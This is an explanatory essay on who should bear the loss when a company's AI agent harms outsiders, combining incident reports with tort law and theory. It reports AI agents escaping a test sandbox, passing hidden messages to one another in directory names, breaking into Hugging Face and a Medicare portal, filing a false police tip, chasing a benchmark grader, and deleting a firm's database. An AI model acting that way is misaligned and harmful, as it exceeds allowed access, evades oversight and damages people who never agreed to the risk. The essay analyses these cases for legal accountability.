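# Who should pay when a company's AI agent harms outsiders

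## What happens when a company's AI agent harms someone outside the company

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. Companies run agents to write code, answer customers, book appointments and move money, and give them logins, tools and often internet access. Sometimes an agent harms a person or firm that had no dealings with the company running it. Who should bear that loss is mainly a question of tort law, which covers claims for damages over civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

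Four roles recur in these cases. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its tools, permissions and tasks. The user gives the agent a particular instruction. The outsider, or third party, is harmed without having signed a contract with the deployer or agreed to the risk. One company can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI did in the best-documented case so far.

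### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It ran the test inside its own research network on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software and return an answer called a "flag". OpenAI (2026) said it left off the filters that keep its public products from doing high-risk cyber work because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages through an internal server that could reach the internet.

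OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a day-by-day account of how the agents got out. They found flaws in the package server that let them send internet requests through it, and they left messages for one another in its directory names. On 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. It found nothing useful there but gained a base for later attacks. The next day an agent collected 14 login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The credentials were exposed on the public web. Over the following two days agents used flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets to run commands on its servers, and took credentials for its databases, code and cloud accounts.

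The agents were looking for test answers and took some from a Hugging Face database, but this did not improve their scores. Many of them already had the correct flag. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's public documentation, which says a grader also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's own grader did not check this.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

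According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to close the flaws, rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials, hire outside forensic specialists and report the matter to law enforcement. The disclosure contains no figure for these losses, and the published sums measure other things. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) put the computing cost of OpenAI's own investigation at between $4 million and $15 million, but noted that OpenAI may simply have moved the computing power over from research. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27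 July, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The $100 million is a demand, and a court might estimate the loss quite differently.

Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the test. The company's site lets outsiders upload datasets, but that does not mean the company consented to a break-in. The Modal customer had not agreed either, nor had the owners of the four accounts on four outside services that, by OpenAI's count in late July, the agents had also used. OpenAI had chosen the models, the task and the reduced safeguards, and it stood to benefit from the results. It was the developer, deployer and user of the agents, so in this case at least there is no dispute about which company should answer for them.

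### Three smaller cases, and one that stayed inside the company

OpenAI held the same three roles in an earlier breach that came to light later. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of its internal agents was researching medical spending and tried but failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The victim was Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of program files and settings and had written a small test file to the server, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*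 (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information.

The delay may have been the more serious part of this episode. OpenAI's security team documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing old agent runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the event, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email the following afternoon. Throughout that time, the vulnerability stayed open and the agency had no reason to look for it.

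The second case involves Anthropic. In October 2026 the company reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, October 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*). Anthropic was both developer and deployer, and the police department was the victim. The tip ended up as spam, so the department lost very little. If detectives had believed the tip, they could have wasted days on it, and anyone it implicated could have suffered greater harm.

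In the third case, an Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a fitness-class booking system and displaced another customer. The user was not an AI company. The victims are the displaced customer and the business whose system the agent got into. The developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer is harder to identify because it depends on how the user got the agent. If a firm offers the agent as a service and decides what it may do, that firm is the deployer. If the user downloaded a model and set up the tools and permissions alone, the user is also the deployer.

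In April 2026, by contrast, a coding agent harmed the company using it, PocketOS, by deleting its database. PocketOS said the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had found an API, a connection between computer programs, that belonged to the company's hosting provider, Railway. The API was unrelated to the agent's task but gave it the authority to delete data. The deletion also erased the latest backups, which were in the same storage volume, and the most recent copy PocketOS could recover was three months old.

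PocketOS's loss may well be worse in money terms than what happened to the Australian fitness customer or the Philadelphia police. But PocketOS was the deployer, the user and the victim. It chose the agent and the hosting provider, and it could have limited the agent's access, kept backups elsewhere or looked for better contract terms. An outsider has none of those options, which is the main reason the law treats the two kinds of loss differently.

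### The kinds of liability

Tort law aims to compensate victims by moving the cost of an injury to whoever is responsible for it. It also aims to deter harm, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Either aim can be met without the other. An insurer could cover Hugging Face's entire loss without OpenAI changing anything, and a heavy fine might deter OpenAI but would not compensate Hugging Face.

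Most accident claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed some care to people in the claimant's position, which usually depends on whether harm to them was foreseeable. Breach means that the defendant fell short of what a reasonable firm would have done. If Hugging Face sued, its lawyers would point to the missing filters and to a package server with a route to the internet. They would also cite OpenAI's admission that an internal team had noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the test and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

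To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. Here OpenAI could point to the credentials that Hugging Face's users had left in public view and the flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In most American states, if such an argument succeeds, it reduces the award but does not necessarily defeat the claim.

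Damage means an actual loss, so the smaller claims would probably fail. A police department that discards one false tip has hardly any loss to claim for. Victims with larger losses may also have difficulty, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. Staff time and investigators' fees after a hack may well count as pure economic loss.

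Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. If it applied here, Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its loss, but OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. An employer is liable when its delivery driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian on the job, even if the employer was careful in hiring and training. Applying this rule to an AI agent is difficult because software, unlike the driver, is not a person who can commit a wrong under current law. Lawyers have also long used "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of another, but software does not become a legal agent in this sense just because it is called an AI agent.

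Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of a defective product. The defect may be a fault in a single item, a flaw in the design of the whole line, or a missing warning. A victim needs no contract with the maker, so an outsider could sue the developer as well as the deployer, if a court accepts that an AI model is a product.

All of this assumes the harm was accidental. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face on purpose, the act would be a deliberate wrong and very likely a crime. Forlini noted that hacking another company is a felony when a human does it, but that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as separate entities or as an extension of the company. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in 2025 under which defendants cannot escape liability by arguing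 that the AI acted on its own. The claimant still has to establish one of the kinds of liability above.

### Human checkpoints

Much of the argument over these rules concerns one precaution, the human checkpoint, at which a person must approve, or can stop, an agent's action before it takes effect. Agents work in a loop in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then proposes the next action. A checkpoint comes after the model proposes an action and before the software carries it out.

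In the PocketOS deletion, a checkpoint would have held the agent's delete command until an employee agreed to a prompt such as "permanently delete the production database and its backups?" PocketOS complained that there was "No confirmation step" on Railway's side. A deployer can also build this step into its own system without depending on a supplier.

In its July test, OpenAI relied on isolation to contain its agents, and once they got past it, no person stood between them and Hugging Face. The closest thing to approval came from another agent. OpenAI described one agent that was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but noted in its reasoning that this went beyond the task, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline.

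Having people check everything an agent does is not practical. Hugging Face's log of the intrusion contained more than 17,000 events, and a reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each would need about 140 hours. Deployers therefore have to choose which actions a person reviews (payments, deletions and logins to other people's systems are obvious candidates) and how many reviewers to pay for. The deployer pays for the review, but when it prevents harm to an outsider, the outsider gets most of the benefit, unless the law makes the deployer liable for such harm.

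### Lawsuits and inquiries as of December 2026

Delangue decided not to sue OpenAI and asked for computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The legal pressure on OpenAI has come from public officials and an advocacy group.

State attorneys general moved first. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August that 15 of them had written to OpenAI telling it to preserve all records of the breach, including notes its agent had left for itself on escaping its controls. They represent Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. They also called on OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful conduct and to stop the testing until it could show that the work was safe, according to the Pennsylvania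 Office of Attorney General, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition believes that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Pennsylvania's announcement misleadingly describes OpenAI as "releasing" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. Such a letter is not a lawsuit, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one is in a much worse position if a lawsuit follows.

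On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." Lotz reported that the suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's data access and fraud statutes. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", and says the incident diverted LASST's work and resources. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization or causing others to do so. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

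California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a suit in San Francisco. The state mainly claims that OpenAI's practices endanger the public, making them a "public nuisance" under state law, and that its safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm they say ChatGPT does to its users, both children and adults, which is mostly a different question from harm to outsiders.

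In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a "rapid review" by agencies. It also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

In the two California suits, LASST wants an order about future conduct, while Bonta wants an order and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. As reported, neither suit seeks damages for Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents broke into, so it could still have to pay for its own repairs even if both suits succeed in full.

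## Why the law separates risks a firm takes on itself from risks it puts on others

PocketOS lost a database to its own coding agent. It had taken that risk on itself, which philosophers call a self-regarding risk. OpenAI created a third-party risk for Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines and hire investigators because of agents that OpenAI was running.

Whether an AI agent harms the firm that uses it or an outsider, the loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a court finds a reason to move it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) calls this the most basic rule of tort law and says people often overlook it. A firm harmed by its own agent seldom has a good reason for a court to move the loss, apart from any promises in its contracts. Outsiders have a better case, which economists and philosophers have made in different ways.

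### Bargaining over a risk

Suppose a firm runs an agent that makes payments, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the firm $1 million and outsiders $4 million. A human checkpoint that would prevent the accident costs $20,000 a year. The firm's own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, so if it never has to compensate anyone, it saves money by going without the checkpoint. Counting the outsiders' losses, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the checkpoint is worth buying. Economists call the outsiders' $4 million an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. If the firm had to bear the whole $5 million, it would buy the checkpoint even if the law didn't require one.

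A customer or supplier is in a better position than an outsider because it can negotiate a lower price, a promise of compensation or a checkpoint, or go elsewhere. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) shows how far negotiation can go, using the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a neighboring farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the third steer costs an extra $3. If not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and a rancher who adds the steer gives up that money. Either way, the rancher will keep the third steer only if it brings in enough to cover the $3 as well as its other costs. The law affects which neighbor ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

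Later economists named this result the Coase theorem. It depends on bargaining being free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase did not regard the theorem as his article's main point, and used costless bargaining mostly to expose errors in the economics of the time. In practice, Coase wrote, people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and the expense prevents many bargains.

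An outsider usually can't get past the first of these steps. Before July 2026, Hugging Face would have had to guess that OpenAI was about to run a hacking test and that the agents would escape. OpenAI had no particular reason to approach Hugging Face either. When the two sides cannot bargain, the legal rule determines how much a firm spends on protecting outsiders as well as who pays afterwards.

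Coase thought that making whoever causes the damage pay was often the wrong answer, because a victim may be able to avoid the harm more cheaply. Hugging Face, for instance, could have fixed the flaws in its systems, and its users could have kept their credentials private. But this argument only works for victims who know they need to protect themselves. Herbosch gives the examples of a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car and a patient whose doctor relies on an AI agent's misreading of a scan. Neither may know any AI is involved, so leaving them with the loss does not make them more careful. A company with public servers, by contrast, expects hackers and can prepare for them, whether they are people or agents.

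### Consent and unequal risk

The moral argument begins with consent. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knowingly and freely accepts a danger generally cannot sue if it harms them. The usual example is a baseball fan hit by a foul ball. A firm that gives an agent access to its own files has similarly accepted a risk, at least if it understood what the agent could do. The owners of the systems that OpenAI's agents entered had not agreed to any such risk.

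Still, lack of consent cannot be enough to justify compensation, because everyone lives with risks they never agreed to, such as the risk from other drivers. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) proposed that victims are entitled to compensation for harm from "nonreciprocal" risks, which are greater than, and different in kind from, those the victims impose in return. Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, but a plane also endangers the people in the houses below, who do not endanger it. Fletcher based this test on a right to equal security, meaning that each person may have as much protection from harm as is compatible with the same protection for everyone else. Society may allow the flights, but someone who bears more than a fair share of the risk should be compensated when it leads to injury.

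On this view a firm may owe compensation even when it made the right decision. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept a ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock, and the shipowner had to pay $500. Fletcher contrasted the reciprocity test with a reasonableness test, which weighs a risk's costs against its benefits and gives the victim no claim if the risk was reasonable. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traced the reciprocity test to Kant and the reasonableness test to utilitarianism.

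Hugging Face did not put OpenAI at any comparable risk, so on Fletcher's test it would have a strong claim even if OpenAI's experiment was well worth running. OpenAI might have an excuse, though, because Fletcher would not make defendants pay if they could not have known about the danger or had acted under compulsion. In one of his examples, a Utah company's blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The court rejected the farm's claim because nobody would have anticipated this. OpenAI could likewise argue that it did not know about the flaw in its package server, though the warning signs in May would weaken that argument. Each incident that becomes public will make the same argument harder for other firms.

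Reciprocity also depends on what other people are doing. One of Fletcher's main cases was *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighboring coal mine. He thought the mine owner should have lost if the dispute had arisen in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and neighbors exposed each other to similar dangers. If most companies come to run agents that sometimes intrude on each other's systems, their risks to one another may become reciprocal, and a company would then have to show carelessness to get compensation. A person who doesn't run agents would keep the stronger claim. So would a small firm whose agent only answers email, if a laboratory's hacking agents broke into its systems, because the laboratory's agents pose a much larger risk than the small firm's.

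In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) found no compelling moral reason for Fletcher's test and argued that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. This changes little for the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI chose to run its test and wanted the results. It could matter more for Herbosch's patient. Patients do not endanger the hospital, so they would have a claim under Fletcher's test. But if the agent makes diagnoses faster or more accurate, patients also benefit, which weakens their claim under Slavny's approach.

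### Bystanders and people on the ground

Courts have used the same distinction in product liability. In the 1960s, American courts began to let consumers sue the makers of defective products without proving carelessness. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car had crossed into oncoming traffic, allegedly because its drive shaft had come loose. California's Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the maker on the same terms. It reasoned that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if anything, because buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable brand.

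Air crashes show how the distinction can lose its influence on the law. Section 520A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars, makes the operator of an aircraft liable for physical harm on the ground even if it took the utmost care. Passengers, who chose to fly, generally have to prove negligence. This difference matches Fletcher's analysis almost exactly, but most states had already moved away from the rule on ground harm when section 520A was published in 1977.

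In December 1984 a plane ran out of fuel over Seattle and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage, causing $3,199.89 in damage. The trial court held the pilot and the plane's owner strictly liable, but Washington's Supreme Court reversed this in 1987. Justice Callow, writing for the majority, noted that twenty-three states had adopted a 1922 model law that made aircraft owners strictly liable for ground damage, but that only 18 states had such a rule by 1945 and six by the time of the decision. He also noted that flying had become safer than driving, heavily regulated by the federal government, and an ordinary part of life. He thought it odd to favor landowners over passengers, who were in at least as much danger but had to prove negligence.

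That last comparison leaves out the passenger's choice to board the plane. Brachtenbach made much the same complaint in his dissent in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*. He wrote that Washington's courts had allowed a restaurant customer to recover without proof of fault when a wine glass shattered in the customer's hand, yet the majority refused this to a "wholly innocent, inactive homeowner". Under the majority's rule, Crosby could still ask the court to infer negligence from the crash itself, but he would have to pay for the garage himself if nobody had been careless.

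The garage owner's position was the same in 1984 as it would have been in 1922, but flying had become safer and more common. The law on AI agents may follow the same path, with courts or legislatures starting with strict rules and relaxing them as the technology improves. Crosby also argued for strict liability because the plane had been on a test flight, and the majority rejected this partly because the government closely regulated aircraft testing. OpenAI would have trouble using that argument, since no American regulator certifies AI agents before a test as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes.

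### From the deployer to the stranger

Few victims of AI agents fit these categories as neatly as passengers and homeowners do, so it helps to consider the victims in order of their distance from the firm running the agent.

The deployer is the party closest to the risk. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand, costing it millions in sales. The retailer chose the system and can try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. Self-interest should make it careful, although it may misjudge the danger. Herbosch points out that a developer cannot fully warn its customers about an agent whose behavior it cannot fully predict. He would therefore give deployers some claim against developers, reduced if the deployers were careless themselves.

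The next group at risk is the deployer's customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that travelers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund, arguing that it was not liable for what its chatbot had written. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this argument "a remarkable submission", ruled that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

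*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is often cited as the case that made companies answer for their AI, but it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts. Hedley (2024) described it on a legal mailing list as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. It also helps outsiders less than it may seem to, because the tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer. The airline also argued that its contract terms protected it, but lost on this point because it never produced them. A company that produced suitable terms might have done better, though consumer law limits how far a firm can use contract terms to avoid liability.

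A counterparty, such as a supplier that accepts an order from the agent, usually has a contract with the deployer too, but may never have spoken to a person or known that it was dealing with software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case discussed in the Solicitors Journal, a failure at a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with the trader that had profited. To decide whether a mistake made the trades invalid, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. This approach works badly for an AI agent, which chooses many of its steps after its programmers have finished their work.

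The owner of a website that an agent visits is closer to an outsider. The site's terms may forbid automated access, but they only bind a visitor who has agreed to them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), an American appeals court held that a company had accepted a website's terms because its software collected data from the site every day and the company knew about the conditions. A deployer whose agent visits a site once may never have heard of the site. The owner could then claim that the agent had trespassed on its computers, but such a claim is hard to win without some damage. California's Supreme Court rejected one by Intel in 2003 because a former employee's mass emails had not damaged or slowed its machines. Website owners can partly protect themselves, though, with passwords, traffic limits and tools that block bots.

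The person displaced from an Australian fitness class had no dealings with whoever provided the agent, and a person named in a false tip to the police would have had none either. Strangers like these could not have bargained over the risk and could have done little to avoid the harm. Yet they may be in a worse position in court than Moffatt, who was a customer.

### One mistake with several victims

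A single mistake can harm people at several of these distances. If a software firm keeps reservations for small hotels and its coding agent deletes the database, the firm loses its records. The hotels, which are its customers, have to deal with angry travelers. The travelers lose their rooms and have no contract with the software firm.

Travelers would probably ask the hotel for a refund, the hotel would claim against the software firm under their contract, and the software firm would claim against its own suppliers. Some of the loss would go unrecovered at each step, because software contracts often cap claims at a year's fees or less, and a hotel may owe its guests the price of the room but not of their flights. It therefore makes more sense to ask who suffered each loss than to label the whole incident as harm to the firm itself or harm to others.

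The software firm's self-interest gives the travelers some protection here, because the backup that saves its business also saves their bookings. That protection is a side effect, and the firm may buy less of it than the hotels and travelers would want. But an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers may leave its deployer's records untouched, and then the deployer's concern for its own data does not protect the stranger.

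A person can have a relationship with the deployer without accepting the risk. Herbosch's patient chose the doctor but may not have known about the AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that some organizations have duties they cannot hand over to others, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. In a non-binding statement on AI harms in July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, concluded that such an organization is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm it had to guard against, even if its decision to use AI was not negligent. The patient's relationship with the hospital then makes the claim stronger.

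### When the only loss is money

For many victims of AI agents, the main obstacle is the rule on pure economic loss. For example, in the 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, contractors carelessly cut a power cable and a nearby factory lost electricity for more than half a day. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. The court rejected its claim for another £1,767 for batches it could not make during the power cut, because that loss did not come from damage to its property.

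The rule exists mainly because financial losses spread. One cut cable can stop work at hundreds of businesses, and their customers and suppliers lose money too. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Lord Denning said in *Spartan Steel* that businesses can protect themselves by buying insurance or a generator. California's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2019 to reject claims from businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage.

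Negligence law allows some claims for pure economic loss, although Laytons' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Legal Liability* states that they "are not possible in the law of negligence". Since 1964 English courts have accepted that a person who gives careless advice may owe damages to someone who reasonably relied on it. Canadian law has a similar exception, and Moffatt won under it although the only loss was money. The exception suits customers who ask a company's chatbot for information, but it is of little use to the fitness customer or Hugging Face, because they did not rely on anything the agents wrote.

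Much of the harm that agents do is of this kind. They misdirect payments, use up staff time, expose passwords and force victims to rebuild systems that still physically work. Whether lost data counts as property damage is uncertain. In insurance cases, a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of computer settings as physical damage in 2000, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data is not tangible property. Strict product liability may not help either. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that in England it covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, and is probably relevant only to AI built into physical products. A new EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, extends strict product liability to software. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company such as Hugging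 Face.

Courts do award purely financial losses for many deliberate wrongs, including fraud. Hugging Face would have had several ways to recover its costs from a human hacker. California's computer crime statute, for example, lets victims claim what they spent on checking their systems, but only from someone who acted knowingly. OpenAI says that its staff did not intend the break-in, and an agent has no legal personality, so Hugging Face might have to sue in negligence, where it would face the economic loss rule. It would then recover less than if a person had carried out the same intrusion. The UK taskforce's statement does not resolve this, since it deals with non-deliberate harm. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, it also expressly excludes the economic torts, which mostly concern deliberate harm to another's business.

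Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when an AI model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, which would close part of the gap. Breaking into a company's servers would surely qualify, but carelessly booking the wrong supplier probably would not. The fear of endless claims is also weaker here than it was in *Spartan Steel*, at least for the company whose servers the agents entered, because it is a single, obvious victim with a repair bill. If that company's customers lost money while the servers were down, the fear would return, and a court could reasonably allow the company's claim and reject theirs.

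### Where the distinction runs out

The difference between risks a firm takes on itself and risks it puts on others is a good guide to who needs the law's help. On that basis, PocketOS has a weak claim to special protection and Hugging Face has a strong one, whether the reason is that Hugging Face could not bargain, did not consent or put nobody else at similar risk. The distinction doesn't settle what form the help should take.

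The right liability rule is still unsettled. Herbosch argues that the case for liability is even stronger when the victim never chose to deal with the AI, and he concludes that strict liability is necessary. A page later, he rejects it for deployers as too inflexible, preferring a duty of care that grows with what the deployer knows about the agent. Ramakrishnan would also keep negligence as the main rule for companies that develop AI models. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries regardless of fault, but treats financial and legal AI differently. His no-fault scheme would have covered Herbosch's cyclist but not Hugging Face.

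## The case for liability only when the deployer was careless

Courts will apply negligence to most accidents involving AI agents unless a statute or a new precedent sets another rule, and several legal scholars think they should. Under negligence, a deployer pays only if the victim can prove that it was careless.

### Why some scholars want to keep negligence

Ramakrishnan starts from the fact that the same AI model can write software, run a sales desk and help with research, whereas courts developed the stricter rules for narrower things such as explosives and factory goods. The duty to take reasonable care applies to almost any activity, and it covers companies that sell nothing. Product liability usually depends on a sale or some other commercial distribution. OpenAI never sold the prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a product liability claim might fail where a negligence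 claim could go ahead. Ramakrishnan writes about developers, but the point applies just as well to a deployer that builds an agent for its own use.

His other main argument concerns benefits that a company cannot charge for. Suppose a firm earns $30,000 a year from an agent that finds and reports flaws in free software. The software's users gain another $50,000 and pay nothing. Even with every sensible precaution, the agent does $40,000 of harm a year to outsiders. If the firm has to pay for all of that harm, it loses $10,000 a year and shuts the agent down, although the agent does twice as much good as harm. If the firm pays only when it is careless, it keeps the agent running. But the argument depends on the outside benefits being real. Without them, a negligence rule would let the firm do $40,000 of harm to earn $30,000, because courts seldom ask whether a careful firm would have taken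 up the activity.

Herbosch makes a similar point about technology that improves with use. The first buyers of self-driving cars pay for the rides they get now, not for the accidents later versions will avoid, so heavy liability in the early years could stop a useful product from maturing. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) also argues that users should be responsible for risks they understood. He thinks it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable when a doctor relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate.

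Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, a Boston College Law Review article, gives three reasons against strict liability for all AI harms. First, the risks vary too much, as a comparison of an AI-enabled treadmill with an AI demolition robot shows. Second, negligence and product liability have long coped with new technology. Henderson would leave potential catastrophes to specific legislation, and expects insurance to cover most of the harms for which victims have no tort claim. Third, he argues that no theory of tort law can justify one system for AI and another for everything else. Under such a split, a pedestrian would have to prove fault if hit by a human driver but not if hit by an AI-driven van.

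These are good arguments against a special rule for AI in general. They are much weaker against a rule for one dangerous kind of agent, such as one that can break into other people's servers. The law already treats blasting differently from driving, and few people think this splits tort law in two.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks liability for carelessness can still push companies toward better controls, as it has in computer security.

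### The Trump administration's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the surest route to safety was making AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the Trump administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

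Existing law does less than Bessent's sentence implies. It usually applies a negligence standard, so the creators are liable only if someone can prove they were careless. Eastland's legal experts doubted that current cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough, and few precedents establish how careful a company has to be.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but disagrees with the administration. He thinks the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their models, since what they find could help a claimant. Because the public depends on developers to discover those risks, he concludes that regulation before release is urgent. Deployers have a similar reason not to keep careful records of their agents' near misses, since those records would be evidence that they knew about the danger.

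### How a court would judge a missing checkpoint

The best-known test for carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge. In January 1944 the barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand decided that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, so it had to bear part of the loss.

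The payments firm in the earlier example fails this test. The checkpoint would cost $20,000 a year, and the accident has a 1 percent chance of costing outsiders $4 million, an expected loss of $40,000. Leaving out the checkpoint is therefore careless even without counting the firm's own losses.

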